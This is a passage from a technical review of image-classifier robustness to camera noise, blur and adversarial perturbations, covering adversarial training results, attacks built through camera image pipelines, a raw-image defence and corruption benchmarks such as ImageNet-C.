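Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) report results in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* that seem to contradict the overall gain. On the same kind of corrupted pictures, an adversarially trained network had a mean corruption error of 1.049, compared with 1 for an ordinary network (lower is better). Training on Gaussian noise gave 0.887, and their own method, which adds noise to a random square of each training picture, gave 0.797.

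Much of the contradiction comes from how the errors are averaged. The usual mean corruption error divides a network's error rate for each corruption by the ordinary network's rate, then averages the ratios. A given change in error rate therefore counts more for corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. In the table above, adversarial training cuts the error rate for shot noise from 40.7% to 17.2%, a ratio of 0.42, but raises it for contrast from 7.8% to 23.0%, a ratio of 2.9. The average ratio over all 15 corruptions that Ford and colleagues list is 1.14, a worse score than the ordinary network's 1, even though average accuracy rose by more than 4 points.

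Results on larger photographs were less encouraging. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training with an L-infinity limit can strongly reduce robustness to the corruptions in ImageNet-C (the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C), especially fog and contrast. Gulshad and colleagues also found that adversarial training made natural perturbations more harmful, in some cases doubling the loss.

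Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trace part of the disagreement to the size of the attacks used in training. Earlier studies often used networks that others had already trained to resist the strongest possible attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained their own networks with a range of limits on attack size.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
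|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| Attacks up to 1/255 (L-infinity) | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Attacks up to 8/255 (L-infinity) | not stated | 73.8% |
| Attacks up to 0.1 (L2) | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise on all pictures | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 93.2% | 85.0% |

A limit of 1/255 raised accuracy by 8 points, while the usual limit of 8/255 slightly reduced it. Training against larger attacks lowers a network's accuracy on clean pictures, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the benefit on corrupted ones. The network that resists attacks best is therefore a poor choice for handling common corruptions.

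The gain almost disappeared on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the ImageNet labels and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Standard training scored 47.5% on corrupted images, and the best simple adversarial training scored 48.4%. Adding Gaussian noise to half the training images gave 55.2%, but the test includes Gaussian noise, which favours this method.

Kireev and colleagues also found a weakness in noise training that is relevant to low-light classifiers. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images with noise of σ = 0.05, its loss was lowest at almost exactly that noise level and rose with less noise as well as more. They call this σ-overfitting. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.05 nearly always moves an image a distance close to 2.8, so training covers a thin shell around each image but not the space inside it. Adversarial training, which searches for the worst point within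 a much smaller ball around each image, didn't show this problem.

Mixing in clean pictures reduced σ-overfitting but did not fully remove it on ImageNet-100. Such overfitting may explain why Diamond and colleagues' classifier hardly improved at 3 lux after fine-tuning for 6 lux. It would also be a reason to train on a range of light levels, as they did in their journal version.

These training experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used Gaussian noise or the ready-made corruptions of public test sets, not values of α and σ measured on a camera. They support a link between resisting small attacks and resisting pixel noise, but they don't show how much accuracy an attack-trained classifier would gain at a particular ISO setting. Measuring that gain would require testing the same classifiers on calibrated camera noise, the measured lens blur and a strong white-box attack. The blur results should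 be reported separately, because adversarial training helped with some kinds of blur and not with others.

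## Adversarial attacks that pass through a camera pipeline

The attacks in the training experiments changed finished images just before the classifier received them. An attacker who changes the scene or the raw image needs a change that still fools the classifier after the remaining steps of the camera pipeline.

### How a camera changes an adversarial pattern

A lens blurs an adversarial pattern along with the scene. If a pattern δ is added to a scene x, the light that reaches the sensor is k * x + k * δ, where k is the lens's PSF, because convolution acts on each part of a sum separately. Suppose the pattern brightens every second column of pixels by d and darkens the columns between them by d. A lens whose PSF has weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ across three columns cancels this pattern completely. A sharper lens with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 keeps 60% of it. Broad patterns pass through both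 lenses almost unchanged.

The image signal processor (ISP) alters the pattern again. Noise reduction can smooth it away, and tone mapping can enlarge or shrink it. With a tone curve that raises brightness to the power 1/2.2, a raw change of 2/255 grows to almost 6/255 at a light level of 0.03, in shadow, but shrinks to 1.3/255 at a light level of 0.5.

Demosaicing can turn one pattern into another. If an attacker slightly brightens only the pixels behind red filters, the raw image contains a fine grid of brighter dots. The ISP interpolates the red values between them, so the finished picture has an even red tint.

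In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) used differences between camera pipelines to build attacks that fool a classifier on images from one camera but not from others.

### Optimising through a stand-in for the ISP

Projected gradient descent (PGD) requires calculating how a small change in each raw value would affect the classifier's loss. A commercial ISP is a sealed chip, so an attacker can see its inputs and outputs but can't calculate derivatives through it. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the ISP, adapting the 2019 method of Tseng and colleagues. The network interpolates the missing colours and passes the result through a U-Net. Training reduces the absolute difference between the network's output and the real ISP's.

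A network trained to imitate an ISP can match its images closely and still give misleading derivatives, because ordinary training compares only the outputs, not how they respond to small changes in the input. In one example, Phan and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a snowbird "Shetland". The attack worked when the imitation network processed the raw image, but when the real ISP processed it, the classifier still chose "snowbird".

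They fixed this by training the imitation further on the kind of input that the attack produces:

1. Compute attacks of varying strength on the chosen images, using the current imitation.
2. Run the altered raw images through the real ISP and record the results.
3. Train the imitation on these new pairs.
4. Compute the final attack with the improved imitation.

With the improved version, the classifier gave "Shetland" a probability of 89% on images processed by the real ISP. The attacker needs a copy of the ISP to run pictures through, but doesn't need to know its design.

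To spare other cameras, the attack minimises

L(f̂(x + δ), t) + Σᵢ L(f̂ᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

with no value in δ larger than ε. Here x is the raw image, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier's output matches the stated goal. f̂ is the imitation of the targeted ISP followed by the classifier, and f̂ᵢ is the same for another camera i. The first term pushes the targeted camera towards t. The other terms keep each remaining camera close to fᵢ(x), its original output. Phan and colleagues got better results by taking a step on the first term and then a step on the others, instead of following the gradient of the whole sum.

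### Success on the targeted camera and on others

For the ISP experiments, Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor, photographed them and added the attack to the recorded raw images. They used two hardware ISPs, the Movidius Myriad 2 and ARM Mali-C71, and two simple software ISPs. One software ISP only interpolates colours, and the other also applies a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but preserves strong edges. The classifier was a ResNet-101 fine-tuned on ISP output.

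In the table, an attack on the targeted camera succeeds if the classifier gives the specific wrong label the attacker wanted. For the other ISPs, any wrong label counts as a success.

| Targeted ISP | Ordinary attack: success | Ordinary attack: errors on other ISPs | Camera-specific attack: success | Camera-specific attack: errors on other ISPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 0–4.3% |
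| Mali-C71 | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 0–4.8% |
| Interpolation and bilateral filter | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 0–4.7% |
| Interpolation only | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 0–4.8% |

Even an ordinary attack often failed on a different ISP. Between the two software ISPs, attacks built for the one with a bilateral filter caused errors 94.3% of the time on the one without it, but attacks in the other direction caused errors only 40.4% of the time. This may be because a pattern strong enough to survive smoothing still works without it, while a pattern built without smoothing may consist largely of variations that the filter removes.

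Requiring the attack to leave the other cameras unaffected barely weakened it. In one case, the classifier labelled a raw image of a Japanese spaniel a "missile" with 95% probability after the Myriad 2 had processed it, but still recognised the dog after each of the other three ISPs. Testing a classifier with only one ISP could therefore miss an attack that works with another.

The limit ε was 2,000 raw units. If the raw files use a 16-bit scale, which runs to 65,535, that is about 3% of full brightness, close to the common limit of 8/255. But the attacker added the pattern after the sensor had recorded the picture, so these success rates apply to someone who can alter data inside the camera, not someone who can only change the scene.

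### Attacks on the lens

In a second experiment, Phan and colleagues altered the pictures on the monitor before photographing them with each of two lenses, a commercial Fujinon and a simple three-element acrylic lens. Both setups used the Mali-C71. The imitation network now had to reproduce every step from the monitor to the finished picture.

Attacks aimed at the Fujinon lens succeeded in 90.7% of cases but caused errors with the plastic lens in only 4.5%. Attacks aimed at the plastic lens succeeded in 91.5% of cases and caused errors with the Fujinon in 5.2%. The attack patterns favoured particular levels of detail, which Phan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the attack exploits what each lens transmits. The example with the striped columns shows the same effect.

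These attacks needed a limit of 20/255 on the monitor because the pattern lost strength in the camera. They also passed through a real sensor with its own shot noise and read noise, so random noise doesn't necessarily stop an attack. However, the camera stood on a tripod facing a bright screen, and the experiment did not vary the light level, so the results don't establish how strong the noise would have to be to hide the pattern.

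The camera can also strengthen an attack. Phan and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues had trained in 2019 to resist attacks. Xie and colleagues had reported a success rate of 26.6% for attacks on the finished picture. Attacks on the monitor image had success rates of up to 58.2% under the same nominal limit of 16/255, but the changes exceeded that limit after the ISP processed the photographs.

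Phan and colleagues say that this does not disprove the earlier result, because the classifier faced larger changes than the original test allowed. But a limit on changes at the classifier's input is not a limit on changes in the scene. The photographs also contained noise and blur, which may have reduced the classifier's margins before the attack had any effect, so amplification might not explain the whole increase.

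Later work looked for attacks that still work when the equipment changes. *CAPAA* (2025) projects patterns onto a scene and optimises them against several classifiers together and for different camera positions, because earlier projections could fail when either changed. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists other recent attacks that include a simulated ISP in the optimisation.

### Rendering the picture again as a defence

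If a camera pipeline can destroy an adversarial pattern, passing an attacked picture through one might defend against the attack. *All You Need is RAW*, which Heide also co-wrote, tests this idea. Its defence estimates the raw image that might have produced the attacked picture, then turns that estimate back into a finished picture for an unchanged classifier.

Three components do the work:

- F is a neural network that converts the attacked picture into an estimated raw image. Its training pictures include copies with added Gaussian noise, so it learns to recover a clean raw image from a slightly damaged picture.
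- G is a neural network that acts as an ISP. It is better at removing adversarial patterns.
- S is a conventional software ISP, which preserves fine detail better.

The defence mixes the two finished pictures in fixed proportions. If I′ is the attacked picture, the classifier receives

I = 0.7 · G(F(I′)) + 0.3 · S(F(I′))

The training data were 20,000 pairs of raw and finished photographs, mostly street scenes, from a Huawei phone and a Canon camera. Training needs no adversarial examples, and the same defence can protect different classifiers or object detectors without retraining.

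The table shows top-1 accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-101. The last column gives the best result among six other defences that alter the picture before classification, including JPEG compression and several denoisers.

| Attack | *All You Need is RAW* | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM), limit 4/255 | 58.85% | 43.85% |
| PGD, limit 4/255 | 66.17% | 50.05% |
| DeepFool (seeks the nearest boundary), L-infinity | 72.04% | 75.97% |
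| NewtonFool (lowers the correct label's probability) | 40.96% | 28.81% |
| BPDA (designed for this type of defence) | 38.85% | 6.39% |

The defence also did better than the alternatives in object detection and in segmentation (labelling every pixel). On Pascal VOC, for example, a detector under PGD at 4/255 had a mean average precision of 60.23% with this defence and 47.22% with the next best. The comparison does not include unattacked pictures, so it doesn't show how much the defence reduces accuracy in normal use.

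### What the raw step contributes

*All You Need is RAW* attributes the results to the statistics of real raw images. Accuracy under PGD was 66.17% with training data from one collection of real raw photographs and 64.12% with another. It fell to 47.29% when the training data were artificial raw images, made by arranging ordinary pictures in a colour mosaic and adding Gaussian noise.

A further experiment replaced the raw images with images from later processing stages. Accuracy under PGD fell from 65.02% with raw images to 59.83% after demosaicing and 50.91% after the tone curve.

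Both experiments support using real raw data, but they don't isolate sensor noise as the reason. The artificial collection differed from the real ones in subjects and processing as well as noise. A more direct test would add calibrated Poisson-Gaussian noise to the artificial images and retrain the defence.

Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the estimated raw image lowered accuracy under PGD only from 68.34% to 67.83%. Noise that strong would obscure most of the picture if the raw values ranged from 0 to 1, so they probably use a larger scale, on which the noise would be much weaker. The result is therefore not good evidence of robustness in low light.

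### An attacker who knows the defence

Most of the attacks in the table were computed on the classifier without the defence, so they test only whether the defence removes patterns that were not designed to survive it. Accuracy was higher under PGD (66.17%) than under FGSM (58.85%), even though PGD repeats and refines the gradient step that FGSM takes once and should therefore do more damage at the same perturbation limit. This is probably because PGD fitted its pattern so closely to the undefended classifier that less of it survived the new rendering.

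The exception is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which takes the defence into account. The attacker runs the picture through the real defence to get the classifier's output. To calculate the gradient, the attacker replaces any step that lacks usable derivatives with a simple function that has them. Because these defences return a picture that looks much like the original, the replacement can simply leave the picture unchanged.

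With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 21.74% under PGD and 0.08% under BPDA. The defence in *All You Need is RAW* kept 38.85% accuracy under BPDA, far more than any other defence in the comparison but 27 points less than under PGD. The BPDA result is therefore the better one to cite for its robustness against an informed attacker, and it is best treated as an upper bound.

For the BPDA attack, *All You Need is RAW* mentions a "slight modification" to the defence at the time of use, so the 38.85% and the other results don't describe exactly the same system.

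An attacker could also use a stronger method than BPDA. The networks F and G have derivatives, and the article acknowledges that someone with access to their weights might attack them. The conventional ISP, S, is meant to protect against this because it has no usable derivatives. But Phan and colleagues had already attacked ISPs that lack derivatives by training an imitation on perturbed images. S should be an easier target than a sealed chip, since it consists of standard software steps, and it contributes only 30% of the final picture. A stronger test, which the published comparison does not include, would run PGD through F, G and a trained imitation of S together.

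### Physics-guided noise in training

Some researchers call noise an "attack" even when nobody has optimised it against a network. For example, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement*, add realistic noise while training programs that brighten dark photographs. They do not measure whether a classifier recognises more objects in the brightened photographs.

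Like Cui and colleagues, they undo the processing of a clean, well-lit picture, add noise and process the picture again, but they also restore the colour mosaic. The noise has variance kx + σ², where k is the α of the Poisson-Gaussian model. For each picture, they draw k at random between 0.001 and 0.01 and σ between 0.0001 and 0.005. A white pixel therefore holds between 100 and 1,000 electrons.

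The enhancement program learns to produce pictures that resemble the clean original and differ from the noisy version. A small network estimates k and σ, which the program uses to adjust its noise removal.

Zhang and colleagues call the noisy pictures "worst-case scenarios", but state that their adversary does not use gradients. The program draws the parameters from fixed ranges without checking which values harm the network most, so the method is closer to training on varied noise than to adversarial training.

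The method seems to help with enhancement. It raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of one program, FourLLIE, from 20.06 to 21.34 decibels on a standard set of dark photographs. Without the simulated noise, the rest of the method raised it only to 20.31. That set has only 15 test pictures, but most of the other programs also improved on a larger set of 1,800.

### What counts as physically possible noise

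A real adversary limited to physically possible noise could have very different powers depending on how "physically possible" is defined. Under the Poisson-Gaussian model, a harmful pattern is possible but extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

An attacker who could freely change each pixel by up to one standard deviation of the camera's noise would be running an ordinary adversarial attack with a limit that depends on brightness. With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, the limit for a mid-grey pixel is about 19/255, more than twice the common limit of 8/255. Each error would look unremarkable on its own, but the attacker could choose them together to mislead the classifier.

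An attacker who can only take repeated photographs and submit the most harmful one is much weaker. If noise has a 1% chance of causing an error in each photograph, 100 photographs give a 63% chance of at least one error. For a photograph with a wide margin, like the one in the linear example, no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

A third possibility is to let the adversary choose the camera settings but not the noise. Write c for a combination of exposure, ISO and blur, and p(x, c) for the probability, over random draws of noise, that the classifier labels photograph x correctly at that setting. Two kinds of worst case are then possible:

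worst setting for the whole test set = minimum over c of [average over x of p(x, c)]

worst setting for each photograph = average over x of [minimum over c of p(x, c)]

Suppose a classifier recognises 70 of 100 photographs with a short, noisy exposure and 70 with a long, blurred one, but only 50 with both. Ignoring random variation between noise draws, its accuracy is 70% under the worst single setting for the whole set and 50% if the worst setting is chosen for each photograph.

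Neither number measures robustness to an attacker who controls individual pixels, because a search over three camera settings covers only a few of the ways 150,528 colour values can change. But with three settings, a tester can try every combination on a grid instead of relying on gradients.

The simulated phone test from 2017 already used a grid of this kind. Across the whole test set, the worst setting was 3 lux with periphery blur, but the published averages are not enough to determine which setting was worst for each photograph.

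The settings an adversarial search finds depend largely on the limits placed on it. If the adversary may raise the noise without limit, the search will return the noisiest setting. The search is more informative when the settings involve a trade-off, such as a longer exposure that reduces noise but blurs a moving subject.

Random noise also makes it easy to overstate how badly a classifier does at its worst setting. A classifier that is right 95% of the time at each of 27 settings will score only about 25% if a tester takes one photograph per setting and counts the scene as a failure whenever any label is wrong. A fair test would use one group of photographs to find the worst setting and a new group to measure accuracy there.

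### Searches for the worst camera setting

The closest classifier studies from 2025 have suitable photographs but do not run this search. *SNAP* (2025) describes photographs of several scenes, taken under controlled light with every combination of shutter time, aperture and ISO, in steps that double or halve the exposure. One pass through the settings took 40 to 60 minutes. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) uses 27 manual settings to find the exposure that helps a classifier most, and the best setting differs considerably between scenes. The worst setting probably does too, so the minimum for each photograph would be worth reporting separately.

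Studies of other tasks and other kinds of degradation come closer to an adversarial search:

- *PaniCar* (2025) reports how an object detector responded to a car with flashing emergency lights at ten shutter times, from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second. The detector's confidence fluctuated more at slower shutter speeds. This was a sweep of the settings, without an optimiser.
- *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes an attack on object tracking in which sound shakes the camera's stabiliser. The optimiser can change only the horizontal and vertical movement and its timing, so the resulting blur stays physically plausible.
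- *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) applies fog to aerial photographs before classification. Ordinary simulated fog left most classifiers with over 90% of their clean performance up to a blending strength of 0.6. The attack then optimises the fog against the classifier.

A comparable low-light test would optimise exposure, gain and blur within a real camera's range. It would use measured values of α and σ and draw new noise for every trial.

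## Sensor noise in standard corruption benchmarks

Testing specific camera settings requires measured values of α and σ, which few researchers have. Most published results on robustness to noise come from ready-made sets of degraded pictures. The best known is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 degraded versions.

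### The noise formulas in ImageNet-C

YAMLE, a software library, includes an adapted copy of the code that generates the pictures. With brightness x on a scale from 0 to 1, the code calculates

shot noise: y = Π[0,1](P(c · x) / c)

Gaussian noise: y = Π[0,1](x + N(0, s²))

The shot-noise formula is the camera model without blur or read noise, with α = 1/c and σ = 0. The constant c is therefore the average number of electrons in a white pixel. The Gaussian formula is the camera model with α = 0 and σ = s.

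The table lists the constants for full-size pictures and the standard deviations that follow from them before clipping.

| Severity | Shot noise: c | α = 1/c | Shot noise at x = 0.5 | Shot noise at x = 1 | Gaussian noise: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.017 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.040 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.083 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
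| 5 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

At every severity, shot noise and Gaussian noise are equally strong at a brightness of about 0.4 (between 0.34 and 0.43). Hendrycks and Dietterich may have chosen the constants to match at the brightness of a typical photograph. In the shadows, Gaussian noise is stronger. At severity 1, a pixel with a brightness of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.08 under Gaussian noise and 0.04 under shot noise. Shot noise leaves a black pixel unchanged. A real sensor would still add read noise to that pixel, but ImageNet-C never combines shot noise and read noise.

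The highest severities represent very little light. At severity 5 the code divides a whole number of electrons by 3 and clips the result, so each colour value can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. A mid-grey pixel receives 1.5 electrons on average and comes out black in 22% of draws. A white pixel averages 0.78 after clipping. In a real camera, read noise would also produce values between these four levels.

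The benchmark's third noise type, impulse noise, has no equivalent in the Poisson-Gaussian model. It turns between 3% and 27% of the colour values black or white.

ImageNet-C also tests blur separately from noise. Its defocus blur spreads each point over a disk that has a radius of 3 to 10 pixels and is the same everywhere in the picture. The benchmark therefore can't measure the extra loss that Diamond and colleagues found when they combined dim light with the blur at the edge of a phone's lens.

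The benchmark's instructions, reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using the saved JPEG files rather than generating new noise. Every classifier then gets the same noisy pictures, but JPEG compression has altered the noise in them.

### The severity scale and a real phone

Diamond and colleagues' graph of Nexus 6P noise covers ISO settings up to 3200 and standard deviations up to 0.08. The mildest shot noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08 at a brightness of 0.38 and 0.13 at full brightness, so every pixel brighter than 0.38 has more noise than the graph covers. Clipping can't explain the difference, because a mid-grey pixel almost never clips and already has a standard deviation of 0.09.

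The graph also sets an upper limit on the phone's α. If the ISO 3200 curve stays below 0.08, then α + σ² is at most 0.08², or 0.0064. A white pixel must then hold at least 156 electrons, compared with 60 at severity 1 of ImageNet-C. Because α is proportional to the gain, the phone would need an ISO setting of at least 8,300 to match severity 1, about 42,000 to match severity 3 and 167,000 to match severity 5.

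The severity scale therefore starts above the noise of this phone at ISO 3200. A classifier that does badly at severity 1 might still work well at ISO 800, but ImageNet-C has no pictures that would show this. Good accuracy at severity 1 is more informative, since a classifier that handles strong noise usually handles weaker noise too. Exceptions include the noise-trained networks of Kireev and colleagues, which did best at exactly the noise level used in training.

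The comparison is approximate because the phone's curves describe noise in raw images, while ImageNet-C adds noise to finished ones. After tone mapping, a phone picture can have noisier shadows than the graph shows.

Shrinking a photograph can have a large opposite effect. ImageNet-C adds noise to pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a photograph from 3,584 pixels wide to 224 by averaging combines 16 × 16 = 256 old pixels into each new one, which cuts independent noise to a sixteenth. A whole phone photograph reduced to the size a classifier needs therefore has far less noise than its raw file. A small object cropped from the photograph without shrinking keeps all its noise.

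YAMLE uses milder constants for images of up to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of those in CIFAR-10-C. Its values of c for shot noise are 500, 250, 100, 75 and 50, so α runs from 0.002 to 0.02. The two mildest levels would fit on the phone's graph. At severity 3, α is 0.01 on this scale and 0.083 in ImageNet-C, about eight times as high. It helps to convert severity levels to α before comparing results from the two benchmarks.

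### ISO noise and low-light noise in 3D Common Corruptions

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo et al., 2022) presents 20 corruptions designed to be more realistic. Most of them use each object's distance from the camera, for example to make fog thicker farther away. The noise corruptions don't need this information. Two of them, "ISO noise" and "low-light noise", combine Poisson and Gaussian noise in one picture, which ImageNet-C never does.

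For ISO noise, Kar and colleagues keep the Poisson part fixed and vary the Gaussian part, which in the camera model means α stays the same while σ rises. Changing the ISO on a real camera affects both parameters. Their method better describes a camera whose light and gain stay the same while its electronics get noisier, perhaps because the sensor heats up.

The next table shows how much this matters. It compares a real fourfold increase in gain, at a quarter of the light, to two ways of raising σ alone. All three start from the values in the earlier examples, α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02. The last three columns give the standard deviation of the noise before clipping.

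| Change | α | σ | x = 0.04 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Four times the gain in a real camera | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Four times σ, same α | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Higher σ, chosen to match at x = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.146 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Raising only σ by the right factor gives nearly the right noise in the shadows but far too little in bright areas. Raising it until mid-grey pixels match makes the shadows much too noisy. A classifier that relies on details in dark fur, for example, could therefore do worse in this test than it would at a high ISO setting.

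The severity levels don't correspond to ISO settings. Kar and colleagues calibrated them with structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of local contrast patterns. For corruptions with no counterpart in ImageNet-C, they increased the strength from level to level while keeping SSIM in a range similar to that of the other corruptions. This makes the levels roughly comparable in visible damage.

Low-light noise models the physics of a camera more closely. Kar and colleagues first darken the picture and then add Poisson and Gaussian noise, which matches a drop in light at a fixed ISO setting. The order matters because darkening the picture after adding the noise would shrink the signal and the noise together and leave the SNR unchanged. With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, darkening a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.05 before adding the noise lowers its SNR from 6.8 to 1.7.

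A classifier that fails this test may have trouble with noise, dark pictures or both. A tester could separate the causes by also running the classifier on darkened pictures without noise.

Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their focus blur by comparing it with blur from Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. They ran a network that estimates surface orientation on both versions, and its errors had a correlation of 0.80. This supports the realism of the blur, although both versions are synthetic. It does not show whether the noise is realistic, which would require a comparison with photographs taken at known ISO settings.

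### Noise and lens blur in street scenes

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, also considered the ImageNet-C corruptions unrealistic and added their own. They tested segmentation networks trained only on clean pictures. These networks label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. The results below come from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 500 validation pictures.

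Their noise formula for a colour channel with brightness Φ, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

noisy value = log₂(2^Φ + w · (L + C))

L and C are Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. L is the same for all three colours of a pixel and produces grey grain, while C differs between the colours and produces coloured specks. The weight w sets the severity.

The term 2^Φ is meant to convert the finished image's brightness into an amount of light, and the logarithm converts it back. The added noise is equally strong at every light level, so the formula contains no shot noise. The noise in the result depends on brightness only because the logarithm is steeper for small values. For weak noise, its standard deviation is about 2.04 · w / 2^Φ, which is twice as large in black areas as in white ones.

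This happens to resemble the noise in a finished photograph fairly well. In the earlier example with a tone curve, camera noise had a standard deviation of about 0.08 at a finished brightness of 0.2 and 0.05 in white areas. Kamann and Rother's formula gives a similar ratio between those two points, 1.7. But the formula's ratio hardly changes with severity, while a real camera's ratio changes with α and σ.

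The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), averaged over all classes. The intersection over union for a class is the area that the network labelled correctly divided by the total area that the network or the correct answer assigns to that class. The table shows the results for Xception-71, the strongest version of the DeepLabv3+ network in the comparison. Kamann and Rother averaged only the first three severities for noise because noise had such a strong effect. They also published SNR values, evidently in decibels, a scale on which 20 means a signal ten times as large as the noise.

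| Noise | Average SNR, severities 1–3 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | 8.6 | 10.8% |
| Gaussian | 10.0 | 14.9% |
| Shot | 10.7 | 19.4% |
| Speckle (grows in proportion to brightness) | 13.8 | 41.2% |
| Kamann and Rother's noise | 17.8 | 50.2% |
| None | – | 78.6% |

The network did much better with the new noise than with the ImageNet-C shot noise, but the new noise was also weaker. Its third severity has an SNR of 14.4, about the same as the first severity of shot noise, at 14.2. The scores in the table rise in exactly the same order as the SNR, so the strength of the noise could explain most of the differences. The results therefore don't show that realistic noise is less harmful. A fair test of realism would compare the noise types at equal SNR.

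A high score on clean images did not guarantee a high score on noisy ones. GSCNN had the highest clean score of all the networks, 80.9%, but scored 6.8% with shot noise and 29.7% with the new noise. MobileNet-V2, a small network with a clean score of 72.0%, scored about as low, with 6.6% for shot noise and 26.9% for the new noise.

Changing one component of Xception-71 had a similar effect. An automatic search had designed the new component, the Dense Prediction Cell, to maximize the score on clean pictures. It raised the clean score from 78.6% to 78.8% but lowered the score with shot noise from 19.4% to 10.7%. Kamann and Rother suggest that such a search overfits to clean data.

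The lens blur used three sets of point spread functions (PSFs), generated with the optical design program Zemax, that get wider towards the edges of the picture. Most networks lost only about 2 points. Xception-71's score fell from 78.6% to 76.4%, while the uniform defocus blur of ImageNet-C lowered it to 60.9%. The mistakes were mainly on distant objects, such as people whom the network missed or labelled as riders.

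The small loss contrasts with the phone test, where Inception-v4 lost almost 13 points from the periphery PSF alone. The lenses and tasks differ, and the phone test applied the periphery blur to the whole picture, whereas much of the picture in the street scenes lies near the centre, where the lens is sharp. Kamann and Rother tested the blur without noise, so their result doesn't show that lens blur is harmless at night.

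The journal version, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Respect to Common Corruptions*, reports that networks generalise well for noise and blur but not for weather or digital damage. If that holds for camera noise, an imperfect noise formula could still be useful in training. It would be less suitable for predicting accuracy at a given ISO setting, because the prediction requires noise of the right strength.

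### Do synthetic corruptions predict real failures?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used segmentation networks trained on clean Cityscapes pictures, including recent designs such as Mask2Former and InternImage. They tested each network on Cityscapes validation pictures with the 15 synthetic ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

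They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of mIoU scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores lie on a straight rising line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

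Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, though not for every type of corruption. The networks' scores on their worst corruptions correlated slightly better with the real results than their average scores did.

A correlation of 0.759 means that the synthetic average accounts for about 58% of the variation between networks on the real photographs (0.759² ≈ 0.58). This makes the synthetic average useful for choosing which networks to test further. A developer can't use it to predict how much accuracy a network will lose at night, because two sets of scores can rise together even if one is 30 points lower throughout.

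Part of the correlation may also arise because a network that segments clean pictures well is likely to do better on both tests. To test whether the corruptions add information, one could check how well the clean scores alone predict the ACDC scores, and then how much adding the scores on corrupted pictures improves the prediction.

The night result is the most relevant to low light, but it relies on a comparison with ImageNet-C's brightness corruption. In the ImageNet-C code, this corruption adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to a picture's brightness, so it makes pictures lighter, whereas night makes them darker. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to the corruption's failure to model night-time conditions.

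Their main analysis doesn't pair shot noise or Gaussian noise with night photographs, so it doesn't directly test whether noise benchmarks predict failures in the dark. Even if it did, a weak correlation would not prove that the noise formula is wrong, because night photographs also contain headlights, coloured street lighting and deep shadows. Photographs of the same scene at several ISO settings would isolate the noise better.

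Agnihotri and colleagues chose severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. For shot noise, however, even severity 1 exceeds the phone's noise at ISO 3200, and severity 3 leaves only 12 electrons in a white pixel. A single severity level therefore can't set all 15 corruptions to a realistic strength.

### Scores on the noise corruptions

Papers usually report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error, scaled so that AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 100%. Lower scores are better.

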